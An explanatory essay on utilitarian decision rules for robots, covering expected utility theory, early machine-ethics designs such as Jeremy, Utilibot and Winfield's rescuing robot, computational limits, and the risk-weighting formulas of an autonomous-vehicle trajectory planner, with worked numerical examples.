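# Utilitarian decision rules for robots: minimising harm, and putting numbers on life, privacy and dignity

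## The parts of a utilitarian decision rule

A utilitarian decision rule for a robot estimates what each available action would lead to, scores the results, counting everyone equally, and selects the action with the best total. Designers could put such a rule into a self-driving car that cannot avoid every collision, a care robot that has to weigh a patient's safety against his privacy, or an autonomous weapon. The rule combines utilitarianism, a moral theory whose classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, with expected utility theory, an account of how to choose when results are uncertain. Mathematicians and economists developed the modern form of expected utility theory in the twentieth century. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022), in *Digital Humanism*, observe that applications of robotics typically rely on optimising calculations of this sort. They think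 combining the two theories is a moral mistake, and they call the combination "Digital Utilitarianism".

### Consequentialism, utilitarianism and harm minimisation

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. A broken promise, for example, matters only through its effects. By itself, the view leaves open which consequences are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of an absurd but still consequentialist theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas.

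Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism in which the right act brings the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. The same encyclopedia entry breaks the classic version into eleven claims. One is that only the total matters, not the average or how evenly people share it. Others are that the consequences for all people or sentient beings count, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to any other. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a designer can use some without the others, and the resulting rule may be consequentialist without being utilitarian.

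Harm minimisation, one such partial version, means choosing the action with the lowest expected total harm and ignoring benefits other than avoided harm. Its nearest relative in philosophy is negative utilitarianism, which judges acts by the pain and other bad things they produce, regardless of the good. The standard objection is that negative utilitarianism seems to recommend painlessly killing everyone, since the dead feel no pain. Similarly, a delivery robot that only minimises harm will generally stay in the depot if that is an option.

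Harm minimisation also differs from the medical maxim "do no harm". A robot that minimised total harm would kill one person to save five. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, explain that the maxim forbids this because it gives priority to not causing harm directly.

Most utilitarians have offered total welfare as the standard for whether an act is right, not as a method for making decisions. Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his calculation before every moral judgement. Similarly, an investor may judge a stock by its total return and still do best by buying an index fund without calculating anything. A robot with a utilitarian decision rule, however, uses the calculation to choose what to do. A critic can therefore attack the robot's rule without refuting utilitarianism, and a utilitarian may have utilitarian reasons not to install it.

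### The five parts, with a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling down a sloping pavement when Ana steps out of a doorway in front of it. Ben is cycling close behind it, slightly to one side. All the numbers below are made up for this example.

The rule starts from a list of available actions, which here are braking, swerving and continuing. It cannot choose an action that the designers left off the list, such as sounding a horn, even if that action would have had the best results.

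The rule next needs the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. If the robot brakes, it may still slide into Ana, and Ben may run into the back of it, so braking has four possible outcomes: nobody is hurt, only Ana is, only Ben is, or both are. Using probabilities departs from classic utilitarianism, which judged acts by what actually happened. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly if judged by the actual consequences, but well if judged by the expected ones. A robot has to use expected consequences because it must act before the results are known.

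Each outcome then needs a value. A utility function assigns these values, giving better outcomes higher numbers. In this example, an unhurt person scores 0, a broken leg −100 and a sprained wrist −40. Ana risks the broken leg and Ben the sprained wrist.

The fourth part is a way of adding across people, or aggregation. In the utilitarian version each person's number goes into one sum at full strength. If *u*ᵢ(*o*) is the value of outcome *o* for person *i*, then the value of the outcome as a whole is

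V(*o*) = *u*₁(*o*) + *u*₂(*o*) + … + *u*ₙ(*o*)

so that an outcome in which both Ana and Ben are hurt scores −140.

Finally the robot takes the action with the best total. Since the outcomes are uncertain, "best" means the highest expected value, the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Here *a* is the action, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the robot takes that action, and Σ means summing over all outcomes. Suppose that braking leaves Ana and Ben each with a 10% chance of injury, and that the two chances are independent. Nobody is hurt with probability 0.81, only Ana with 0.09, only Ben with 0.09, and both with 0.01. The expected value is 0.81 × 0 + 0.09 × (−100) + 0.09 × (−40) + 0.01 × (−140) = −14. Because the two people's losses are added together, it is quicker to work out each person's expected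 loss and add the two, which gives the same answer.

| Action | Chance that Ana breaks a leg (−100) | Chance that Ben sprains a wrist (−40) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.10 | 0.10 | −10 − 4 = −14 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.50 | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Continue | 0.60 | 0 | −60 − 0 = −60 |

The robot brakes. Now let the pavement be wet, so that the chance of sliding into Ana under braking is 0.20 instead of 0.10. Braking falls to −20 − 4 = −24, swerving stays at −20, and the robot swerves. One probability has changed, and Ben's chance of injury has gone from one in ten to one in two. (Whether Ana's gain can justify Ben's loss at all is the objection from the separateness of persons.)

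With the pavement still wet, someone points out that Ben works with his hands and will lose weeks of pay, so the designers change only the value of the sprained wrist, from −40 to −60. Braking now scores −20 − 6 = −26 and swerving scores −30, so the robot brakes again, even though the street and the machine are the same as before.

The engineer sets two parts of a utilitarian decision rule, the valuations and the data with their probabilities, and the rest is calculation. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call these two parts "setscrews".

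The same calculation can leave out Ana and Ben. Suppose that, on the dry pavement, the robot's operator scores only its own costs: 1 for the late parcel if the robot brakes, 3 for a scraped wheel if it swerves, and nothing if it continues, because an insurer pays for Ana's leg. The robot then continues. It is optimising in the formula's sense, and its rule is even consequentialist on a broad definition that includes egoism. But the rule is not utilitarian, because it serves only the operator. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld note more generally that engineers can apply the same calculus to utility, economic return or the preservation of nature.

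Utilitarianism and harm minimisation can recommend different actions if the robot's cargo changes. Suppose the robot is carrying fifty concert tickets, and each ticket-holder gains 3 units if the tickets arrive before the doors close. They will arrive in time only if the robot continues and does not hit Ana. The expected benefit is 0.40 × 50 × 3 = 60, which raises the total for continuing from −60 to 0. The utilitarian rule now favours continuing over braking, which scores −14. A harm-minimising robot still brakes, because it does not count the benefit of the concert. Few people would want the utilitarian answer here, and a defender of the rule would probably reply that 3 units is far too much for a concert when a broken leg is only 100. That may well be right, but it is an objection to the values, which the formula does not supply.

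### Why a ranking is not enough

Designers need scores that reflect how much worse a broken leg is than a sprain, and a sprain than a scare, because ranking outcomes is not enough to choose between uncertain options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If getting wet scores 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the scores are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4.

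These numbers usually get their meaning from gambles. Suppose being unhurt scores 0 for Ana and a broken leg scores −100. If she says that a 40% chance of a broken leg would be exactly as bad as the certainty of a sprained wrist, then the sprained wrist must score −40. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with temperature, but once they are fixed, her answers determine the rest of the scale.

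### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when this method will work. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning prospects whose outcomes have known probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, there are four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
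- Transitivity: someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who finds B at least as good as A still does so after the same chance of the same third thing is mixed into both.

If a person's preferences meet all four, there is a utility function on which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit. If her preferences break any of the four, no such function exists.

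The conditions can be disputed. Completeness requires a verdict on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and it is doubtful that a reasonable person must have one. Continuity rules out the view that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people say they hold that view, but they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. A designer who wants to prohibit trading certain harms for any benefit has to give up continuity or place constraints outside the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), on the rivals to expected utility, lists incommensurable goods among four major challenges to the theory, along with infinite value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

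Preferences can satisfy all four conditions of the theorem without being moral. The operator who cares only about late parcels and scraped wheels can satisfy them, because expected utility theory is a minimal account of rationality and does not address which desires are appropriate. According to Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their function (the fact that the distances between its values carry information) had any normative significance. The theorem also does not show how the chooser makes decisions. Several philosophers have objected that someone whose choices fit a utility function need not actually have one, and the objection seems to apply equally to a robot that follows a short list of fixed rules.

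The theorem also does not justify adding Ana's utilities to Ben's. Each person's scale comes from their own preferences and has an arbitrary unit. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by three, her broken leg scores −300, but she would still make the same choices, so the new scale represents her just as well. On the dry pavement, however, braking now totals −30 − 4 = −34 against −20 for swerving, so the robot swerves into Ben's path because of a change of units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares assuming that Alice's utility of 10 equals Bob's 10 to assuming that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. Philosophers have proposed many ways to compare utilities between people, but all have been criticised.

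The table avoids the problem only by stipulating that a broken leg scores −100 whoever suffers it. That rule is workable and may be a good one, but it is a moral decision about how much each person's losses count, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about individual choice.

### Where moral judgement enters

Estimating the chance that a robot will slide on wet paving is a factual matter, even if it is hard. Deciding what counts as harm, how much weight to give each harm, and how to add the harms together requires moral judgement.

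What counts as harm is not always obvious. Hutler and colleagues think a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe inconveniences her without harming her, while a cleaning robot that knocks away an old person's cane may cause serious injury. A surgical robot has to count a nicked artery as a harm, but not the planned incision. They would also include emotional, financial and reputational harms and harms to dignity, and one of them is building a "harm ontology", a structured catalogue that links features of objects to the vulnerabilities of the people nearby. The choice of what to list as a harm can be enough to change a robot's decision. Suppose the designers of the delivery robot count each missed concert as a harm of 3 units, instead of counting each concert attended as a benefit. Braking then causes 14 + 150 = 164 units of harm and continuing causes 60 + 90 = 150, so the harm-minimising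 robot, which previously braked, drives on towards Ana.

How bad a harm is depends partly on what makes a life go well. Classic utilitarians counted only pleasure and pain. Others count the satisfaction of preferences. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering recommends this approach for machines, on the grounds that a robot serving people's preferences would not impose an outcome that nobody wants. Pluralists add other values, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. To sum them, they have to give each a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Some pluralists doubt that such a number exists for every pair of values.

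A plain total is one of several ways to combine the values in a decision. Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are worse off. Some consequentialists add up the goods within one person's life but not across people. A cautious designer might use maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or whose worst-off person fares best. On the dry pavement, the worst outcome of swerving is a sprained wrist for Ben, at −40, and the worst outcome of braking is injury to them both, at −140. The robot would therefore swerve under maximin, even though it brakes when it compares expected totals.

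## Why optimisation suits a machine, and what it cannot compute

Engineers have practical reasons to make a robot score each option with a single total. The totals rank the options, so the robot can act even when its instructions conflict. Suppose a care robot is told not to wake a patient and to give her a pill at six, but at six she is asleep. If the designers have given sleep and medication a weight each, the robot compares the two numbers and either wakes her or waits. The total also accounts for uncertainty, because a less likely harm counts for less.

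Engineers can also estimate consequences by simulation, as the roboticist Alan Winfield points out in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*. He adds that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, consequentialism is inherently algorithmic, and a machine would compute utility more reliably and impartially than a person. That is plausible for the arithmetic, but the machine may still start from bad estimates.

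Much of the machinery exists already. Planners commonly search for the course of action with the lowest cost, and reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, sets out the usual model, a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each such move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The system looks for a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every state, with the highest value of

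E[R(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γR(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …]

Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and action at step *t*, R is the reward, and E is the expected value. If the designers make the reward equal to the welfare of everyone affected, the system maximises expected total welfare, with later welfare discounted. An engineer with a working planner might therefore hope to make it ethical by rewriting only the reward function.

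### The early designs

The computer scientist James Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, listed what a consequentialist robot would need: a way of describing the situation, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting what each would lead to, and a method of evaluating the result. He placed the ethics in the evaluation, which he wrote as

Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or goodness that person *i* receives and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that person. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same. Other settings favour people who are badly off, or people the agent knows. The formula also needs a list of who counts as a person, and Gips asked whether it should include people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots.

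Gips himself doubted that the design would work. He saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in predicting people's well-being in a form that could be added or even compared, and he thought a set of moral rules was more promising.

Two further designs appeared in a volume of symposium papers from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2005). One was Jeremy, a program that applies Bentham's version of utilitarianism, with pleasure as the only good. Jeremy relies on the user for its predictions. As *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes it, the user types in each action and the name of each person it affects, then estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result will be for that person and how likely it is. The program turns the first estimate into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the second into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two, adds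 up the products for each action, and recommends the action with the highest sum. A fuller formula, which appears in the website CogSci Summaries' summary of a 2007 article by the Andersons, also multiplies by how long the pleasure lasts.

A user is deciding whether to practise the drums at home. She is very likely to enjoy it very much, which gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Her neighbour is somewhat likely to find it somewhat unpleasant, which gives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the total is 1.1. A walk would very likely be somewhat pleasant for her and make no difference to him, for a total of 0.8. Jeremy recommends the drums. If she remembers that a second neighbour is in the same position as the first, the total for the drums falls to 0.6 and Jeremy recommends the walk.

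The scale is also very coarse. Nothing scores below −2, so one person who is very likely to suffer the worst result contributes −1.6. Three people who are very likely to be somewhat pleased contribute 2.4, which outweighs this. A finer scale would help, but someone would have to decide how far below −2 it should go.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a human with the same information, because it does the arithmetic strictly and can consider every action. They gave up the theory anyway because it could permit killing one person to save five. Their later work uses several duties, and the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. They also found that simple weights could not express how the duties relate. This counts against one of the main attractions of using a single total, which is that it turns a conflict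 of duties into arithmetic.

The other 2005 design, described in *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005), was a household robot that would mop the floor, make tea and wipe the kitchen counter, choosing whatever gave the highest expected well-being for the person living there. That person would wear a sensor transmitting heart activity, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot would feed these readings into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to estimate, for example, the chance of a stroke given high blood pressure and numbness. A second network would cover dangers in the home, such as a fall on a wet floor. A third would add the robot's possible actions and their utilities, and a planner would solve the result as a Markov decision process. In an emergency the robot would call for help, give aspirin and oxygen, and send the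 readings to the hospital.

Cloos put the utilities on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature above 108°F scores −1000, and a high fever of 104°F might score −800. He argued that the scale was not arbitrary because biology fixes the optimal values, but it does not fix how bad a departure from them is. On these numbers, the fever is exactly as bad as a 90% chance of death with a 10% chance of perfect health (0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 = −800), a gamble few patients would accept to be rid of a fever.

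The first version of the Utilibot would monitor only one person. Cloos planned to introduce a second person in version 3.0, along with tools from game theory. The earlier versions are therefore utilitarian only in a limited sense, because they never have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

### Winfield's rescuing robot

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts that had given real robots even limited moral principles, one by the Andersons and one by Winfield's own group. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) reported the second in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual square of 60 centimetres a side serving as a "hole". One robot, called A after Isaac Asimov, had to reach a goal on the far side. Another, H, stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

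Robot A had a "consequence engine", a simulator of itself, H and the arena. Every half second the engine tried out about thirty possible next moves and simulated each one ten seconds ahead. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a simpler case, in which 0 means safe and 10 means fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
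| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right, colliding with the human | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action is equally safe for the human, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

A rule that added the two columns would make the same choice, since colliding totals 8 and standing still totals 10. But if a collision scored 6 for both the human and the robot, colliding would total 12, and a robot that counted its own damage equally would stand still and let her fall. Winfield's rule is consequentialist, but it does not maximise a plain total. It would still send the robot to the rescue, because the robot's safety counts only after the human's.

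Robot A avoided the hole in every run when it was alone, and intercepted the H-robot in every run with one present. The researchers then added a second H-robot, so that two "humans" headed for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, robot A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

Robot A sometimes set off towards one H-robot, turned towards the other, and reached neither, although Winfield (2014) points out in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot* that there was time to save one. The engine recalculated every half second with no memory of its previous choice, and the two rescues scored about the same. Robot A succeeded in the other runs largely because small differences in starting position and timing made one danger show up first.

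The engine assumed that H would continue in a straight line, which was not quite true, and each recalculation corrected the error. But recalculating also kept the robot from sticking to a rescue it had begun. A utilitarian would accept either of two equally good rescues, so tossing a coin and keeping to the result would probably have saved more. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought it needed an ethical basis, not an engineering one.

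The experiment also made perception easy, because a tracking system supplied the robots' positions and the researchers programmed the hole into the simulation. According to *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, other proposed systems likewise assume that the robot already has the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering.

Formal checks on a robot's choices do not show that its predictions are correct. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built a model of the consequence engine and verified that it followed the intended principles. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that they did this by converting the numerical scores into logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or the robot suffered it. The proof covers only the choice among predicted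 outcomes, so if the simulator predicts wrongly, the robot can follow its principles and still drive into someone. The Andersons' "ethical Turing test", described in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), has a similar limit because it compares the machine's answer to a dilemma with an ethicist's only after someone has described the dilemma.

### How much there is to calculate

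Robot A compared single moves, but saving both H-robots takes a sequence of moves. With thirty possible moves, there are 900 plans of one or two different moves in a particular order. Simulating ten seconds of each plan means simulating 9,000 seconds in total. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so this would take about 15 seconds, but the robot had only half a second. In one of the failed runs, it was too late to save either H-robot by 14.8 seconds.

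Choosing between longer plans takes much more computation. Stenseke separates choosing from predicting by imagining an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan. Comparing *n* single actions is then easy, because it takes only *n* questions. But actions can interact, so the value of a plan may differ from the sum of its parts, and the robot has to ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 15 for four actions. If order matters too, as it does when a robot can warn someone about a wet floor before or after mopping it, four actions give 64 plans. Thirty actions give more than a billion combinations even when order is ignored. Winfield's simulator, which runs sixty simulations a second, each covering ten seconds, would need about 207 days to test them all.

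Real robots have no oracle, and prediction is also hard. Computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard, and so, in general, is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems. The Utilibot relies on Bayesian networks. Cloos wanted version 2.0 to use a model in which the robot cannot observe everything that matters. Stenseke notes that finding the best policy in such a model is undecidable if the robot must plan for an endless future, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. If the future has a fixed end, the problem is solvable in principle, but generally not in a realistic time.

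Utilitarianism by itself sets no limit on how far to trace an action's consequences. A fall on a wet floor can lead to a hospital stay, which affects the patient's family and whoever would otherwise have had the bed. It also sets no limit on which alternative actions to consider. Gips observed that a utilitarian about to eat in a restaurant must ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children. Similarly, a utilitarian robot about to mop a kitchen would have to consider whether it could do more good elsewhere.

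Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible is less damaging to utilitarian robots than it sounds, because the results concern the worst cases of very general problems. Many particular problems are small or have a structure that makes them easy. For instance, a computer can quickly work out the probabilities in a network where each variable depends only on the one before it. Stenseke also finds serious difficulties for machines based on duties or virtues, so the results give no general reason to prefer those.

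### Whether an approximation is enough

A utilitarian can reply that a robot doesn't need to find the best possible plan. Cloos made a version of this reply in 2005, distinguishing a standard of rightness from a method for making decisions. A robot that usually brakes in time does a lot of good, even if another manoeuvre would have scored slightly higher.

The reply answers the charge that a utilitarian robot is impossible to build, but it leaves open how close to the best result an approximation must come. Some approximation methods guarantee a result within a certain distance of the best one, but Stenseke points out that this distance can be large. The best plan might be worth 100 and the approximation 50, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. In Winfield's arena, if both H-robots can be saved and count equally, saving either one meets a guarantee of half the best score,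 so the guarantee gives the robot no basis for choosing which one to leave.

A utilitarian might say, without contradiction, that designers should choose the approximation with the best consequences, but comparing the consequences of all the approximations is at least as hard as the original problem. In practice designers would run trials and count the injuries, and they would have to decide when the trials end, which injuries count and which people to watch.

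Each of these simplifications can change what the robot does. Suppose a freshly mopped floor takes twenty minutes to dry, the risk of a fall adds 0.5 points of expected harm per minute until then, and a clean floor is immediately worth 5 points. A robot that plans twenty minutes ahead calculates 5 − 10 = −5 and does not mop. One that plans five minutes ahead calculates 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and mops. The designers may have chosen five minutes to save computing time, but the harm falls on anyone who slips in the twelfth minute. Discounting has a similar but milder effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fall ten steps away counts about a third as much as a fall now.

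Simplifying the probabilities can leave out rare disasters. Stenseke cites a method that approximates Bayesian networks efficiently if they contain no extreme conditional probabilities, such as values near zero. But many of the worst events in a home have probabilities near zero on any given day. An engineer who rounds these up or removes them to make the method work changes how cautious the robot is.

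The choice of which harms to count also matters. The first Utilibot measures well-being by vital signs, so being watched all day counts as a harm only if it affects the resident's pulse or another vital sign. Cloos had good reasons to start with vital signs, since a robot can read a pulse but cannot easily detect embarrassment. But the difficulty of measuring embarrassment is no reason to think it matters less.

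The choice of whose harm to count can be even harder to notice. The Utilibot is supposed to mop when its user is least likely to walk through the kitchen, which it learns from past observation and the user's calendar. A cleaner or a visiting grandchild has no profile in the system. If the cleaner comes every Tuesday afternoon while the user is out, the robot will mop then, and the total will not include the cleaner's risk of falling.

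## Turning a possible collision into a number

A self-driving car replans about ten times a second as the traffic moves, and it has to make simplifications of this kind each time. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote their simplifications as formulas and published the code.

The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues generates many possible trajectories (paths with a speed at each point) and calculates the risk each one poses to every nearby road user. It groups the trajectories by whether they are physically possible, free of a predicted collision and below a maximum risk. It then scores each trajectory in the best available group. The vehicle follows the one with the lowest score for a moment, and the planner starts again. The score includes the average risk to everyone, which is the utilitarian part.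 Geisslinger and colleagues added three more terms because they thought a low average could hide an unfair distribution of risk.

### Predicting the collision

The candidate trajectories differ in speed and sideways position, and each covers the next two seconds. In the dissertation that grew out of this work, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) reports that looking further ahead took more computing time but brought no significant improvement. When it looked only one second ahead, the car could not properly assess the risk of overtaking.

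Winfield's rescuing robot predicted that others would keep going in a straight line. This planner instead uses a neural network, which takes as input up to two seconds of a road user's past movement, the movement of those around her, and a map. For every tenth of a second ahead, the network predicts her most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The collision probability is the share of that probability that falls where the car would be. For a cyclist who will probably ride straight on, most of the probability falls in her own lane and a little falls in the car's.

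This probability covers only uncertainty about where other people will go. It leaves out the chance that the sensors have missed someone, or that the car will not follow its own plan exactly. The spread also ignores kerbs and walls, so it assigns some of the probability to places no vehicle could reach and too little to the road itself. Geisslinger points out that the planner therefore underestimates the probability of a collision.

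Multiplying probability by harm gives a risk for each moment of the trajectory, and the planner keeps only the highest. Adding the risks up would count the same collision many times, since a cyclist in the way after 1.0 seconds is probably still in the way after 1.1. But if two moments involve separate dangers, the planner ignores the smaller one.

### Estimating the harm

The harm estimate starts from physics. When road users A and B collide, the change in A's speed is

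Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kilograms and moving at 10 metres per second hits a pedestrian of 75 kilograms who is standing still. The pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10 ≈ 9.5 metres per second, and the car's by about 0.5.

A second formula turns the change in speed into a harm between 0 and 1:

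H = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises with Δ*v*. Geisslinger and colleagues used logistic regression to fit the constants to a database of crashes in the United States, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more from the same change in speed. The constant *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. In the raw data, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side because there is always someone in the driver's seat. The researchers made the two sides equal so that the planner would not treat passengers as safer to hit.

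The curve gives the probability that a collision causes an injury graded 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard medical scale. So a harm of 1 means that a serious injury is certain, but not necessarily that the person dies. The researchers did not want to decide in general whether death or a lifelong disabling injury is the greater harm, so they made the scale depend on factors such as speed and mass, which make injuries worse on any view.

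This choice makes the planner's risk easy to interpret. Multiplying the chance of a collision by the chance of serious injury in that collision gives roughly the chance that a given road user will be seriously injured. Adding up these risks across road users gives the expected number seriously injured, which a road authority could check against its statistics.

But declining to rank death against disability still affects the scores. Two collisions with the same chance of a serious injury get the same score, even if one is far more likely to kill. A collision that will certainly sprain Ben's wrist, but almost certainly do nothing worse, scores close to zero. The designers have in effect given every injury above the threshold the same value and every injury below it none. That may be a defensible policy for a car, but it is still a valuation, and a scale in money would require a different one.

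The scale leaves out property damage, age, gender and quality of life. It also leaves out the number of people in each vehicle, because the car's sensors cannot reliably detect it. The planner counts all road users equally and treats each vehicle as one road user, so a full minibus counts the same as a car with only a driver.

### Scoring the distribution of risk

If R*ᵢ*(*u*) is the risk to road user *i* on trajectory *u*, and there are *n* road users, the utilitarian term is the average:

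J_B(*u*) = [R₁(*u*) + … + R*ₙ*(*u*)] / *n*

Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. As long as the same road users appear on every trajectory, it ranks the trajectories exactly as the total would. The equality term is the average difference between two road users' risks, taken over all pairs:

J_E(*u*) = Σ |R*ᵢ*(*u*) − R*ⱼ*(*u*)| / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

The maximin term depends on the greatest harm that anyone would suffer in a collision, whatever the probability of that collision:

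J_M(*u*) = [max H*ᵢ*(*u*)]^γ

where γ is a number no smaller than 1. The planner multiplies each term by a weight and adds them up.

Suppose a car has two paths past three people. On path A, each of them has a collision probability of 0.2 and a harm of 0.5. On path B, one person has a probability of 0.3 and a harm of 0.8, and the other two each have a probability of 0.02 and a harm of 0.5. Multiplying probability by harm gives a risk of 0.10 for each person on path A, and risks of 0.24, 0.01 and 0.01 on path B.

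| Term (lower is better) | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.10 | 0.087 |
| Equality | 0 | 0.153 |
| Maximin, with γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.60 | 1.04 |

A planner that looked only at average risk would take path B. Equality and maximin both favour path A, and so does the sum.

Maximin makes up most of each sum because it is built from harm alone, while the other two terms are built from risks, which are usually small because they include a probability. If the chance of the bad collision on path B falls from 0.3 to 0.001, the average risk on that path drops to 0.007 and the equality term to 0.006, but the maximin term is still 0.8. The sum is then 0.81 for path B and 0.60 for path A, so the planner still takes path A, giving three people a one-in-five chance of a collision to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a worse one.

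In real driving the imbalance would be even greater, because risks are usually close to zero. The exponent γ is supposed to correct it. Geisslinger set γ by experiment so that the maximin costs were on average about as large as the others. With γ = 10, a harm of 0.8 counts as 0.107 and a harm of 0.5 as 0.001, and the planner still takes path A, which costs 0.101 against 0.120 for path B. With γ = 20, it takes path B. An engineer who tunes γ to bring two quantities into the same range can thus change who is put in danger. Raising γ also gives large harms more weight relative to moderate ones. At γ = 10, the harm of 0.8 counts about 110 times as much as the harm of 0.5, compared with 1.6 times on the original scale.

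Geisslinger gives a simple example against using each principle alone. A planner using only average risk would choose a 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person over a 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each of two people. One using only equality would choose certain harm of 1.0 for both people over a 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one of them. One using only maximin would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each person. He concludes that a planner needs all three principles.

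Combining them does not always remove the fault. Suppose two people have risks of 0.10 and 0.02, and another trajectory would raise the second person's risk to 0.04 without helping anyone. The average risk rises from 0.06 to 0.07, but the difference between the two risks falls from 0.08 to 0.06. If these two terms have equal weights and the greatest harm is unchanged, their sum falls from 0.14 to 0.13, so the planner chooses the trajectory that raises the second person's risk. Philosophers call this levelling down. It cannot happen if the weight on equality is less than half the weight on average risk, a condition that designers can easily meet if they know about it.

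### Discounting the risk of those at fault

The last term reduces the importance of a road user's risk if she is responsible for it:

J_R(*u*) = Σ *rᵢ*(*u*) R*ᵢ*(*u*)

Here *rᵢ* is her degree of responsibility, from 0 up to but not including 1. The planner subtracts this term, using the same weight as for average risk, so the whole risk cost is

J_Risk = *w*_B J_B + *w*_E J_E + *w*_M J_M − *w*_B J_R

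(One text copy of the preprint repeats J_B where J_R belongs, which would cancel the utilitarian part altogether. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has J_R.)

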